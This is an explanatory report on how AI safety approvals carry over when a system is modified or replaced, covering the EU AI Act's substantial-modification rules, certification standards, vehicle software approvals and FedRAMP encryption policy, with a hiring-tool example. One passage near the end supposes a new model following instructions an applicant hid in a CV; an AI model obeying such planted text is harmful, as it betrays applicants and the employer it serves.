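# Successor-system provisions in AI safety standards: how obligations carry over when a system is replaced or upgraded

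## Why replacing an approved AI system raises a safety question

A successor provision is a rule about what happens to an AI system's safety approval when a new version, model or architecture replaces that system. The approved system is called the predecessor, and its replacement is called the successor system. Under such a rule, some duties, approvals and evidence carry over to the successor, and the developer must renew the rest.

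Approved AI systems need a rule for replacements because developers change their products frequently, while an approval describes a product only as it was when tested. Suppose a vendor tests a program that ranks job applicants, documents the results and sells the program to retailers. A year later, the vendor replaces the language model inside it with a newer one. The retailers see the same name and screen, but the old test results may not apply to the new rankings.

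"Successor provision" is a descriptive label, and lawmakers and standards bodies use various other terms. The European Union's AI Act uses "substantial modification", which roughly means an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it passed assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes how neighbouring laws define the same term differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must affect a product's cybersecurity compliance or alter its intended purpose. European guidance on medical-device software uses the term "significant changes", and other documents cover the subject under change control, re-evaluation or reassessment. "Material change" is a neutral name for any change large enough to require renewed assessment.

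### Who approves an AI system, and on what evidence

The company that built an AI system is often the one that approves it. Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, such as the CV-sorting software cited in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the provider must take it through a conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), following an older EU regulation, defines this as demonstrating whether a product, process or service fulfils specified requirements. Providers of hiring, education and law-enforcement tools do the assessment themselves, which the Act calls internal control. The provider of a biometric system may do the same only if it fully applies the official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body,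 an officially designated outside certifier, examines its quality management and technical documents. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, generally goes through that product's own procedure.

Public authorities sometimes do the assessment themselves. Aviation regulators, for example, certify aircraft designs. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the European Commission assesses certain AI systems supervised by its AI Office before they go on the market.

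An "approved" system may have passed an external assessment, or its maker may have signed the declaration without one. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) describe external assessment as more reliable because the assessor is independent. But Jacobs and colleagues report a standing criticism from legal scholars that the certifiers are private bodies under contract to the providers they assess.

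Whoever does the assessment, approval is based on tests, documents and a stated purpose. Ferrario describes the technical file that the AI Act requires, which covers the system's main components and how the provider developed them, the performance measures and the reasons for choosing them, how risks are handled, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The file also records the intended purpose, which is the use the provider designed the system for, including its context and conditions. The documented version, purpose and performance together form the assessed baseline for comparing later changes.

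Providers have some say in where the baseline lies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A vendor that has its hiring tool assessed for every job in a shop, not just entry-level ones, does more work at the start and less later. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no baseline because nobody has assessed it for a defined use.

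Assessors can test only the version they are given, using existing data. Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts in 2022, including an audit manager who would not infer from a clean result that a system "will stay fine the whole time". They also cite the grocery service Instacart, whose algorithm for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock goods fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. A successor provision does not address this kind of decay, since it takes effect only when somebody alters or replaces the system. Catching this decay requires monitoring or an approval that expires.

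### Five kinds of change

CERRE's paper gives the example of a retailer that buys a hiring tool assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level jobs. Variations on the example show that different changes affect the relevance of the evidence from that assessment in different ways.

A routine update repairs a fault or closes a security hole, and the tool keeps ranking the same people in the same way. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, allows makers to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance, as long as the changes do not affect compliance. With AI, it can be hard to know whether they do.

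Retraining keeps a model's design but adjusts its internal parameters using new data. The retailer's personnel department might regularly retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications. The tool's purpose stays the same, but its performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed said that assessors cannot foresee which data will matter, since something that looks significant may have little effect, and vice versa. One data scientist worried about a system "becoming biased along the journey".

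Replacing the underlying model is a bigger change. Many products are now software built around a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that can do many different tasks. Another company often supplies this model. The vendor of the hiring tool can replace it without changing anything else, and in CERRE's example the replacement significantly affects the tool's predictive accuracy. Every test result that depended on the old model's output is then in doubt, though documents about, say, who reviews the shortlist may still be accurate.

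A change of architecture alters how the system's parts work together. If the vendor lets the model search the web for information about candidates, or divides the ranking among several models that pass work to one another, the system can fail in ways the original testers had no reason to look for.

A company can put a system to a new use without changing its code. The retailer starts using the model to score current employees for promotion, based on their attendance records and performance reviews. Nobody has validated the model on these data, and tests on outside applicants provide little evidence of how well it scores employees.

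The amount of engineering a change requires is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence it undermines. The categories also don't cover every change. A manager who lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu may change the tool's risks without retraining or replacing anything.

A system may also undergo several changes at once. Ferrario describes a system that sorts a hospital's emergency patients into high and low priority and is licensed to twelve institutions in the country. A respiratory outbreak alters the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and introduces a new type of explanation for each decision. The hospital's own engineers make further modifications that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy holds steady. The provider insists that it is still the same system,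 but many of the clinicians want a full reassessment. Accuracy alone cannot settle the dispute, because the clinicians are complaining about the explanations, which no longer help them talk to patients' families.

### What can happen to the old approval

The most permissive of a rule-maker's four options is to let the approval continue. The AI Act does this for systems that keep learning after sale, as long as the provider determined the changes beforehand and included them in the original assessment. A predetermined change plan, which describes future changes and their tests and limits, extends the same idea to updates that people make.

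The approval can also continue after a recorded check. The provider compares the change with the baseline and writes down why the approval still holds, so that an inspector can read the record later. FedRAMP, the US government programme that clears cloud services for federal agencies, takes a similar approach to encryption software. Its *Using Cryptographic Modules* (2026), a preview of new rules, requires suppliers to document whether each encryption module they run is an officially validated version or an update of one.

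Partial reassessment requires more of the provider, who repeats the tests that the change could have affected and keeps the other results. This works if someone can tell what the change affected, which is fairly easy with a new motor in a machine. The people Brecker and colleagues interviewed were doubtful that it works for AI. In their experience, a round of learning very often means reassessing the entire system.

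Under the strictest provisions, the approval lapses. Under Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new and should undergo a new conformity assessment if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance. The provider may still have to redo only part of the work, because, as CERRE points out, the Blue Guide doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

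### Two ways to get the rule wrong

If the rule for carrying over an approval is too loose, a successor can be sold on the basis of tests that were run only on its predecessor. The buyer of a hiring tool described as "assessed" has no easy way to notice. The same problem can arise without a full replacement, because a long series of updates, each too small to count as a substantial modification, can leave a system very different from the version that was assessed. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, but concedes that this would add compliance costs.

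Changing one AI system can also make another less safe. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, to raise an alarm if they deteriorate on the ward afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's risk classes. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarm may now perform worse, although it has not been changed and both approvals remain valid. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible wherever one system uses another's output.

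An over-strict rule does harm by discouraging repairs, as encryption software shows. US federal rules call for encryption modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard, and each validation applies to a particular version. When someone finds a vulnerability in that version, the patched version has not yet been validated, so a supplier may be unable to both comply with the rule and fix the vulnerability. FedRAMP therefore distinguishes an "update stream", which has the latest patches whether or not they are validated, from a stream that carries only validated patches, even when newer ones exist.

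In January 2025, FedRAMP announced a policy that puts fixing known vulnerabilities first (*Focusing on Delivery*, 2025). Coggill (2025), in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*, said more bluntly that earlier restrictions had prevented organisations from applying critical security updates. Coggill was writing on the blog of Canonical, which had an interest in the change because it supplies cryptographic modules for its Ubuntu operating system. Still, FedRAMP is unlikely to have rewritten the policy if the restrictions had never conflicted with security updates.

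For AI, the evidence of this second error is thinner. In interviews, Brecker and colleagues found that the burden of reassessment was among the main reasons organisations avoided continuously learning systems. Organisations also typically did not retrain their models, but a main reason for that was fear of making them worse. The interviews were mostly in German and took place before the AI Act became law. They show reluctance but don't measure how many safety fixes a rule held up. Leaving a model alone can be expensive. The property company Zillow lost $304 million after its house-buying algorithm failed to keep up with the market, but no approval rule caused that loss.

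Under Regulation 2026/1744, the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of that system without new certification as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change triggers the full requirements. Some concession of this kind is hard to avoid when products are already on the market before a law applies, but it also gives the vendor of an ageing hiring tool a good reason not to change the design, even to fix flaws.

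CERRE wants routine changes to be generally exempt from reassessment, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series that included its paper, and companies like these would gain from a lenient reading of the rules. Even so, the FedRAMP episode suggests that the concern about discouraging improvements is sound.

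FedRAMP eventually chose to sort updates by what they contain. Under its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), suppliers may run updated versions of validated modules, but this permission does not cover new algorithms included in an update. This distinction is easy to make in encryption, where each algorithm is separate and named, but much harder to make for a new version of a language model. The same parameter file can correct one dangerous behaviour and unintentionally change several others, and a regulator cannot approve the correction without also accepting the other changes.

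## What an approval covers: the organisation, the system or the version

The vendor of a hiring tool can hold several certificates, and replacing the language model inside the tool may affect each one differently. One might cover how the company manages AI, another the tool as a product, and another a particular version of the software. The vendor's website may say only "certified", but a buyer has to know what a certificate covers to tell whether it still applies after the replacement.

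### Certifying the organisation

The best-known certifiable standard for AI applies to organisations, not to their products. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually known as 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, processes and responsibilities through which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation sets the boundary of this management system, which can include several AI systems, and must document it. It also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

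Two clauses deal with change. Clause 6.3 covers the management system itself, which the organisation must change carefully and in a planned way, according to Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*. Clause 8.4 is more relevant to a new model. Cyberday's *AI system impact assessment* paraphrases it as requiring the organisation to reassess a system's effects at regular intervals and whenever somebody proposes or makes a significant change. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's guide to the companion standard on impact assessments, gives changes in use, data or legal context as examples.

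So the vendor should study how a new model would affect applicants before switching to it. The vendor does this study itself, and the standard doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the result. An auditor may look at the record on the next visit, but by then the new model could have been ranking applicants for months.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, clients must tell their certifier about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard it is certified against. Clause 8.5.3 gives examples, which are changes to ownership, key staff, sites and the scope of operations, and major changes to processes, but it doesn't mention replacing a product's model. The certifier must then "take action as appropriate". PJR's *Beyond Audit* (2022) describes how PJR, a certification body, interprets this. PJR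 does nothing about changes it considers insignificant. For significant ones, it and the client agree a written amendment to their contract, and PJR may audit the client at short notice if the matter can't wait for the next regular audit.

These certificates run in three-year cycles. Under European Accreditation's *EN ISO/IEC 17021-1*, the certifier cannot extend a certificate if it hasn't finished the recertification audit by the expiry date. It then has six months to complete the outstanding work and restore the certificate. If it misses that deadline, it must repeat at least the main stage of the initial audit. A vendor could replace its model every few months and keep the certificate throughout, provided it followed its own procedures. This isn't improper, because the certificate is not evidence that a particular model ranks people fairly, but it becomes a problem when a buyer assumes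 that it is.

Some certification schemes have more specific rules for model changes. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, requires companies in its AI security assessments to document, test and approve every change of model before deployment. The rule expressly covers new versions and moves to "completely different models", regardless of who built the model. Companies using an outside model must also obtain and review its release notes. Assessors check a sample of the change records.

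This rule is effectively a weak successor provision, although it isn't called one. The company approves the new model itself, under its own software change policy, and the rule sets no pass mark. An assessor can confirm that a test took place without learning whether the new model did worse than the old one.

### Certifying the product

Product certification gives the certifier more say. ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* (2012), sets the rules for certifiers and counts software as a product. The scope of each certificate must identify the product, the certification scheme and the dated edition of the standard that the product meets. The scheme largely determines how narrowly the product is identified. A certificate for release 4.2 leaves very little room to argue about whether it still applies after a change of model,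 unlike one for "the hiring tool".

IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), written for certifiers of electrical equipment, goes through the standard clause by clause. The contract must require the client to report "without delay" any change that may affect its ability to meet the certification requirements. The examples overlap with those in the management-system rulebook, but also include modifications to the product or to how the client makes it. A new language model in a hiring tool is clearly a modification to the product.

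The certifier then decides whether to evaluate the changed product, have the results reviewed and issue a revised certificate. If it skips any of these steps, its records must explain why. Whoever evaluated the product must not also make the final decision.

A vendor that replaces the model in a certified product without telling anyone breaches the conditions of certification, even if the new model works perfectly. ISO/IEC 17065 lists "providing information about changes to the certified product" among those conditions, separately from the technical requirements on the product. Once the certifier has established a breach, it can let the certificate continue under conditions such as closer surveillance, narrow its scope to exclude particular variants, or suspend or withdraw it. If the scope is narrowed, the vendor might keep its certificate for customers still on the old model and lose it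 for everyone else.

The main weakness is that the client is the first to judge whether a change "may affect" conformity and should be reported. A vendor that sincerely believes its new model is equivalent to the old one may therefore report nothing. The standard also does not require the client to delay the change until the certifier has answered, although an individual scheme could add such a rule. DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026) lists a new edition as a final draft, with a public enquiry that closed on 28 October 2026.

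### Tying the approval to a version

Vehicle regulators tie approvals more closely to software. UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing software updates. Each vehicle type also needs its own approval. The manufacturer can give the software behind an approved function, such as steering, an identification number called an RXSWIN. An inspector can read this number electronically from the vehicle and compare it with the approval documents.

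Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the manufacturer goes to the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. The identification number also changes, but it stays the same if the update does not affect the approval.

The number therefore identifies an approved state of the software rather than each build. This avoids the problem that security patches caused for US encryption modules, but the authority has to trust the manufacturer to sort updates correctly, so it audits the update process as well as the vehicle.

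A vendor could easily give an AI system such a number but would struggle to know when to change it. Engineers who alter one module of a braking program can usually trace which functions depend on it. They usually can't trace what retraining changes in a language model, so the vendor could rarely declare an approved characteristic unaffected without retesting it. The vehicle rules still matter for AI because, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, none of the AI Act's conformity assessment procedures currently applies to AI in vehicles.

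### The combination in the EU AI Act

Under the procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body must approve both the organisation's quality management and the system's technical documents. Jacobs and colleagues note that this procedure largely mirrors Module H1, one of the standard assessment procedures in EU product law.

Changes to the quality system and changes to the AI system fall under separate rules. The provider must tell the notified body about intended changes to the quality system, or to the list of AI systems it covers, and the body decides whether to reassess. However good its quality system is, the provider must also report any change to the AI system, such as a new model, that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

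For AI in a regulated product, the Act adds only a few points of Annex VII to the product's own procedure. These don't include the point about reporting changes to the AI system, so the manufacturer has to check the product's own law to find out whom to tell.

The certificates also expire. The relevant article, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 44 Certificates*, limits them to five years for AI covered by the Act's list of product laws and four years for the listed uses, such as biometrics. The provider can request extensions of the same length, but each requires a reassessment. A supplement remains valid only as long as the certificate it supplements. If a notified body approves a new model by supplement at the end of the third year of a four-year certificate, the whole system still comes up for reassessment one year later.

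If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

Four years is a long time in AI. A four-year certificate issued on the day ChatGPT was released would have expired at the end of November 2026. Expiry is still a useful backstop, because it forces a reassessment even if the provider has judged every change to be minor.

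Most of the listed uses don't have this backstop. Providers of hiring tools assess themselves, so they have no certificate to expire. After the original self-assessment, the provider alone judges whether a replacement matters, unless the authorities intervene. New York City, by contrast, requires a bias audit of AI hiring tools every year, as Brecker and colleagues mention. An annual audit will catch a change of model that the vendor considered too small to report, though possibly not until eleven months after the change.

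European standards are supposed to supply the practical detail. Ferrario notes that JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is preparing harmonised standards for the AI Act. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing its text. That approval doesn't give certificate holders a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. Under the Act, only harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal provide that presumption.

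The committee wrote a separate draft standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's own quality-system requirements and put it out for public comment in October 2025. Article 17 of the Act requires a provider's quality system to include procedures for managing modifications but does not describe them, so prEN 18286 should turn that duty into steps a company can follow. Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist, biometrics providers must go to a notified body.

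### When a changed system is still the same one

All these rules depend on someone being able to tell whether the changed system is still the one that passed. Ferrario treats this as a case of an old philosophical problem, whether an object remains the same object when its parts are replaced. The proposed answer comes from the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who hold that an artefact's identity depends more on its function and the setting it was designed for than on its materials.

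Under the theory as adapted to AI, a system stays the same between two dates if it keeps the same technical function, "trustworthiness profile" and trustworthiness level. The profile is a set of documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, robustness, fairness and explanations. The level is an overall score for how well the system meets those commitments at a given time.

On this test, the clinicians in Ferrario's hospital example are right. The provider's fairness constraints and new type of explanation changed the triage system's profile, and the month of overnight retraining probably reflected a fall in its level. Unless the original documents provided for these changes, the hospital now has a different system, however accurate it is.

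Ferrario argues that the AI Act already follows much the same logic, with the intended purpose in place of the function and the assessed requirements in place of the profile. The Act has no formula for combining measurements into an overall level, and no test for whether two systems on the market at the same time count as the same system. Ferrario's example is a vendor that offers two airports face-recognition systems built on the same open-source models, one of them faster and more expensive. The question becomes serious when an authority finds a fault in one product and must decide whether to recall a near-copy sold under another name. It also arises when a vendor moves some customers to a successor and leaves others on the predecessor.

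The criteria are hard to apply as they stand, and Ferrario presents them as a conceptual aid, not a validated procedure. A hiring tool's function is clear enough, but ChatGPT's technical function is to generate text from prompts, whether someone uses it as a therapist or to review scientific papers. Ferrario accepts that function alone is not enough for such systems, and wants providers to document the roles they take on and list prohibited uses.

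If the overall level had to match exactly, any small fluctuation would create a new system, so Ferrario suggests using broad plateaus, such as high, medium and low, and considering reassessment when a system crosses from one to another. Ferrario expects the choice of boundaries and the weight of each component to vary with the designer and the context, and asks providers to declare and justify these choices.

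A combined score also lets a gain in one dimension offset a loss in another. Ferrario regards a temporary decline in one dimension as tolerable if the others stay high. For a hiring tool, that could mean tolerating worse treatment of older applicants because overall accuracy had improved, which an employment tribunal is unlikely to accept. Taken literally, the theory also implies that a system becomes new when it improves enough to reach a higher plateau, although the paper discusses reassessment only for declines.

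For successor systems, the most important feature of Ferrario's theory is that it leaves out the model, so a vendor could replace the entire language model and still have "the same system" as long as the function, commitments and scores matched. This is partly reasonable, because people affected by a system care about its behaviour and not its parameters. But the scores cover only what the original testers thought to measure. A new model might follow instructions that an applicant has hidden in a CV, a weakness nobody tested for because the old model couldn't read the hidden text. The AI Act is more cautious, since Recital 128 also covers changes of software architecture. Ferrario's conditions seem more useful as a guide to what providers should document than as a rule for deciding when an approval ends.

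### What a baseline has to record

Nobody can compare a successor with a poorly documented predecessor. Ferrario's checklist for comparing two systems works just as well for an old and a new version. It includes the intended purpose, the people the system is meant for, excluded uses, and assumptions about its surroundings, such as the presence of a human reviewer. For performance, it lists the metrics, test data, test procedures, acceptance thresholds and known limitations, along with evidence that later measurements use the same scoring rule. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) has headings for the models in a system, how they were developed, and the regions and languages in which the system will operate.

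Ferrario's list also calls for "version/configuration identifiers". In a product built on a language model, that short entry has to cover a lot. If a hiring tool's rankings changed and someone wanted to find out why, they would need a record of:

- The model's weights, which are its learned parameters, or at least a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Settings that affect the output, such as how much randomness the model uses, belong here too.
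- The data used to train or adjust the model, and any documents it looks things up in. If the retailer rewrites its job descriptions, the rankings can change while the model stays the same.
- The prompts, meaning the vendor's standing instructions to the model. One added sentence about gaps in employment could alter many shortlists.
- The tools the model can use, such as web search, and what it may do with them.
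- The safeguards around the model, such as filters, monitoring and human review, including who does the reviewing and when.
- The thresholds, both the cut-off for the shortlist and the pass marks in the original tests, with a note of who may change them.

The record should also keep the system's output for each test case, not just the averages. Suppose the old and new models each correctly classify 90% of test applicants as suitable or unsuitable. If they misclassify different applicants, they disagree about 20% of them, even though their average accuracy is the same.

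A vendor that rents its model from another company usually can't fingerprint the weights. It can record the exact version name and the dates of use, save the outputs, and periodically rerun the same test cases to see whether the results have changed. It needs to do this while the old model is still available, because once the supplier shuts the model down, the vendor can't run a test that the original assessment left out.

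## Substantial modification of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

A vendor with a good record of its original system can measure how far a new version differs from it, but it also needs a rule for how large a difference requires a new assessment. For high-risk systems in the EU, that rule starts from the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) of the AI Act. The July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements but did not change this definition.

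Those requirements do not apply until December 2027, so no authority has yet had to decide whether a change to a high-risk system was substantial under the Act. Anyone predicting such a decision has to rely on the Act's wording, some older product law and a few hypothetical cases.

### The definition, element by element

Springlex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*, a page from an unofficial online copy of the Act, reproduces most of the definition of substantial modification. The term covers a change to an AI system after its release that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

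The definition concerns changes to the whole system, of which the model is only one part. CERRE sorts the possible changes into four layers. The first covers changes to the model, such as training it further on different data. The second covers adding tools or data sources to the system, or rewriting its prompts. The third covers changes to the safeguards, such as replacing a filter. The fourth is organisational, and it fits the definition least well. If a retailer replaces two trained reviewers with a manager who approves each shortlist in a minute, human oversight, which is one of the high-risk requirements, gets worse. But it is doubtful whether this counts as "a change to an AI system".

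Changes made to a system before its release are part of development. A provider can release a system by placing it on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge. It can also release a system by putting it into service, which means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use or starting to use it itself.

Software companies often test a new version by sending a random share of their users to it. CERRE points out that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment could trigger a new assessment. If the hiring vendor sends every tenth CV to a new model, that model ranks real applicants. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems, subject to a testing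 plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved.

Because of the words "foreseen or planned", a change is not a substantial modification if the provider described and assessed it at the start, for example in a predetermined change plan. The words also make the first assessment the reference point for every later version, however many years have passed.

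The requirements relevant to substantial modification are those in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A different section covers the provider's quality management, so a provider that reorganises its testing department has not substantially modified its AI system, although it may have to tell its notified body if it has one.

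The definition requires that a change affect compliance, while Recital 128 requires only that it "may affect" compliance. Recitals help to interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so the definition should prevail. A vendor could then test a new model before release and, if it found no relevant change, release the model without a new assessment. Under the recital's wording, a real possibility of an effect would require a new assessment, whatever the tests found. The vendor has to do some testing under either wording, because it has no other way to tell whether it needs a new assessment.

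The alternative condition, a modified purpose, requires no technical change and no effect on compliance.

The AI Act's articles on substantial modification do not apply to AI in machinery, because Regulation 2026/1744 moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. A company that makes a robot arm with an AI-controlled safety stop will instead use the Machinery Regulation's test, which depends on whether a change creates new hazards or increases risk.

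### What a substantial modification leads to

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, so a vendor of hiring software would have to repeat its self-assessment before selling the new version.

Recital 128 refers to a "commonly established notion" of substantial modification in EU product law, and CERRE traces this notion to the Blue Guide. The Blue Guide treats a modified product as new if three criteria are met: its original performance, purpose or type has been modified in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and the modified product is supplied or, where the relevant law covers this, put into service. There is a parallel test for software.

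The Blue Guide lets a manufacturer keep its tests and documents on aspects that a modification does not affect. A vendor that replaced the language model in its hiring tool would therefore have to rerun the accuracy and robustness tests, but it could keep, for example, its analysis of how the tool stores applicants' files. The vendor would still have to declare that the entire new system complies, even though some of the supporting evidence dates from the old one.

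This concession depends on someone correctly identifying the unaffected aspects, which is hard with a language model. It also rests on non-binding guidance. The EU is revising the wider product-safety framework behind the Blue Guide, and in June 2026 CERRE expected a proposal for the European Product Act before the end of the year.

### Four changes to a recruitment tool

In the main version of CERRE's recruitment example, a retailer has a tool that passed assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the tool to evaluate employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends whether they fit the position. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated them. Promotion is a separate entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the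 video feature introduces a new type of data. CERRE also presents four variants, each changing one detail, but doesn't say whether any of them is a substantial modification.

In one variant, the retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises, without adding data or functions. The better reading of the text seems to be that this is a substantial modification. The definition refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed", and this tool was assessed for ranking candidates against a defined profile for entry-level retail work. Tests on applicants for checkout jobs provide little evidence about how it ranks accountants. The argument against is that the tool still ranks outside applicants, so it stays within the same entry on the list. CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be presumed substantial, but finds the position unclear when a purpose expands within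 a single entry.

Regular retraining on recent applications is harder to classify. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, and a vendor could easily have foreseen the retraining and set limits on how far the results may move. These points weigh against treating it as a substantial modification, as does CERRE's general wish to exempt routine changes. But CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include retraining that alters accuracy for different subgroups. If the first assessment didn't mention retraining, or mentioned it without limits, a measurable shift in subgroup accuracy would point towards a substantial modification.

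The retailer may also struggle to detect the shift. Checking whether retraining has hurt applicants from one ethnic group requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law specially protects. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 extends this permission to deployers such as the retailer, if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be adequate. The permission doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

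In the third variant, the personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. The vendor can argue that it foresaw these changes because it built the controls. The tool's risks may still change a good deal, even though the code and training data stay the same. Extra weight on uninterrupted employment would probably count against parents who took time off, and a lower cut-off gives the human reviewers more CVs to read in the same time.

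A control that lets users choose any value from 0 to 100 is weak evidence that the vendor assessed every value. If the vendor tested only the default, settings far from it seem unforeseen. The vendor can avoid this dispute by testing a range and limiting the controls to it. If it doesn't, a retailer that chooses a setting far from the default may become the system's provider in law, as anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can.

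In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Of the four variants, this is the most likely to be a substantial modification, because in CERRE's example the swap significantly affects predictive accuracy, which is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. However, the system's purpose is unchanged, and the vendor may have planned for new models.

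The Act's exemption for systems that continue to learn, which CERRE mentions as another possible way out, doesn't seem to cover a vendor that installs a different model, because Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The vendor would have to show that it foresaw the swap in its original assessment. If it had only written in the technical file that "the model may be updated from time to time", it would have predicted the change without assessing it.

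### Whether an improvement affects compliance

Suppose the new model is more accurate than the old one for every group the vendor tested. On the widest reading of the definition, the update still affects the system's compliance, because accuracy is a legal requirement and any change in it counts. Almost every useful update would then be a substantial modification. On the narrowest reading, a change affects compliance only if it makes the system non-compliant. The rule would then add very little, since a vendor already may not sell a non-compliant high-risk system, and a new assessment could only confirm that the system fails.

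An intermediate reading, on which a change affects compliance when the old evidence no longer shows that the system complies, makes better sense of the text. CERRE's position is similar in practice. It describes changes after which a system meets the requirements "to a different degree", and suggests that guidelines should cover new functions that raise risks and changes that significantly affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. It favours adding numerical thresholds to these criteria where feasible, but doesn't propose any.

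Under the Blue Guide's general test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the hazard or increases the risk. Article 3(23) has no such condition, so a new model that was better in every respect would probably fall outside the Blue Guide's test but could still be a substantial modification under the Act.

Vendors rarely know that a new model is better in every respect. Average accuracy might rise from 85% to 90% while accuracy for applicants over 55 falls from 84% to 78%. The vendor can find this out only by testing group by group, and those tests are a large part of a new assessment. An exemption for proven improvements would therefore mainly save paperwork and, for systems that need outside certification, time waiting for the certifier.

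### How far a broad first assessment can reach

A broad initial conformity assessment can spare a vendor disputes about more than job types. If it covers retraining and a range of cut-offs, the vendor has foreseen those changes too. CERRE even asks whether a sufficiently broad assessment could cover the model swap.

This tempts vendors to describe a tool's purpose broadly, for example as "supporting personnel decisions", and then claim that almost nothing falls outside it.

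Claiming a broad purpose would mean more work for the vendor, because the high-risk requirements apply to everything the purpose covers. A vendor that names forty types of job needs suitable data and tests for all of them, and without them the first conformity assessment is defective. A broad purpose also helps less with the compliance test for substantial modification than with the purpose test. When the vendor replaces the model, it has to show that the new one works for all forty types of job. According to CERRE, even changes the provider planned in advance must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

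A broad initial assessment is a legitimate way to reduce later work if the vendor actually carried it out. For hiring tools, however, nobody outside the company has to check this before sale. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market, may examine the file afterwards, perhaps only after complaints.

The Act lets a provider classify a system in a listed area as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work. A program that puts CVs into a common format might qualify. The rules on substantial modification then don't apply, so the provider can replace the model without assessing whether the change is substantial. An authority that disagrees with the classification can challenge it under Article 80. The provider should also revisit the classification when a successor does more than its predecessor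 did, for example if the formatting program starts scoring how well each applicant fits the job.

### Small updates that add up

Suppose the vendor's hiring tool shortlists women at 95% of the rate for men at its first assessment. Each monthly update lowers that figure by one percentage point. The vendor compares each release with the one before and treats the one-point difference as noise. After twelve updates the figure is 83%, and the vendor has never recorded a change worth reporting.

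The Act's definition uses the initial conformity assessment as its reference point, which suggests that the vendor should compare the twelfth update with the version it originally assessed. But the definition also refers to "a change", in the singular, so a vendor could argue that the twelfth update caused only the twelfth point.

CERRE proposes a periodic review of accumulated updates in case lenient treatment of individual updates undermines the rules. CERRE doesn't specify how often the review should happen or who should do it.

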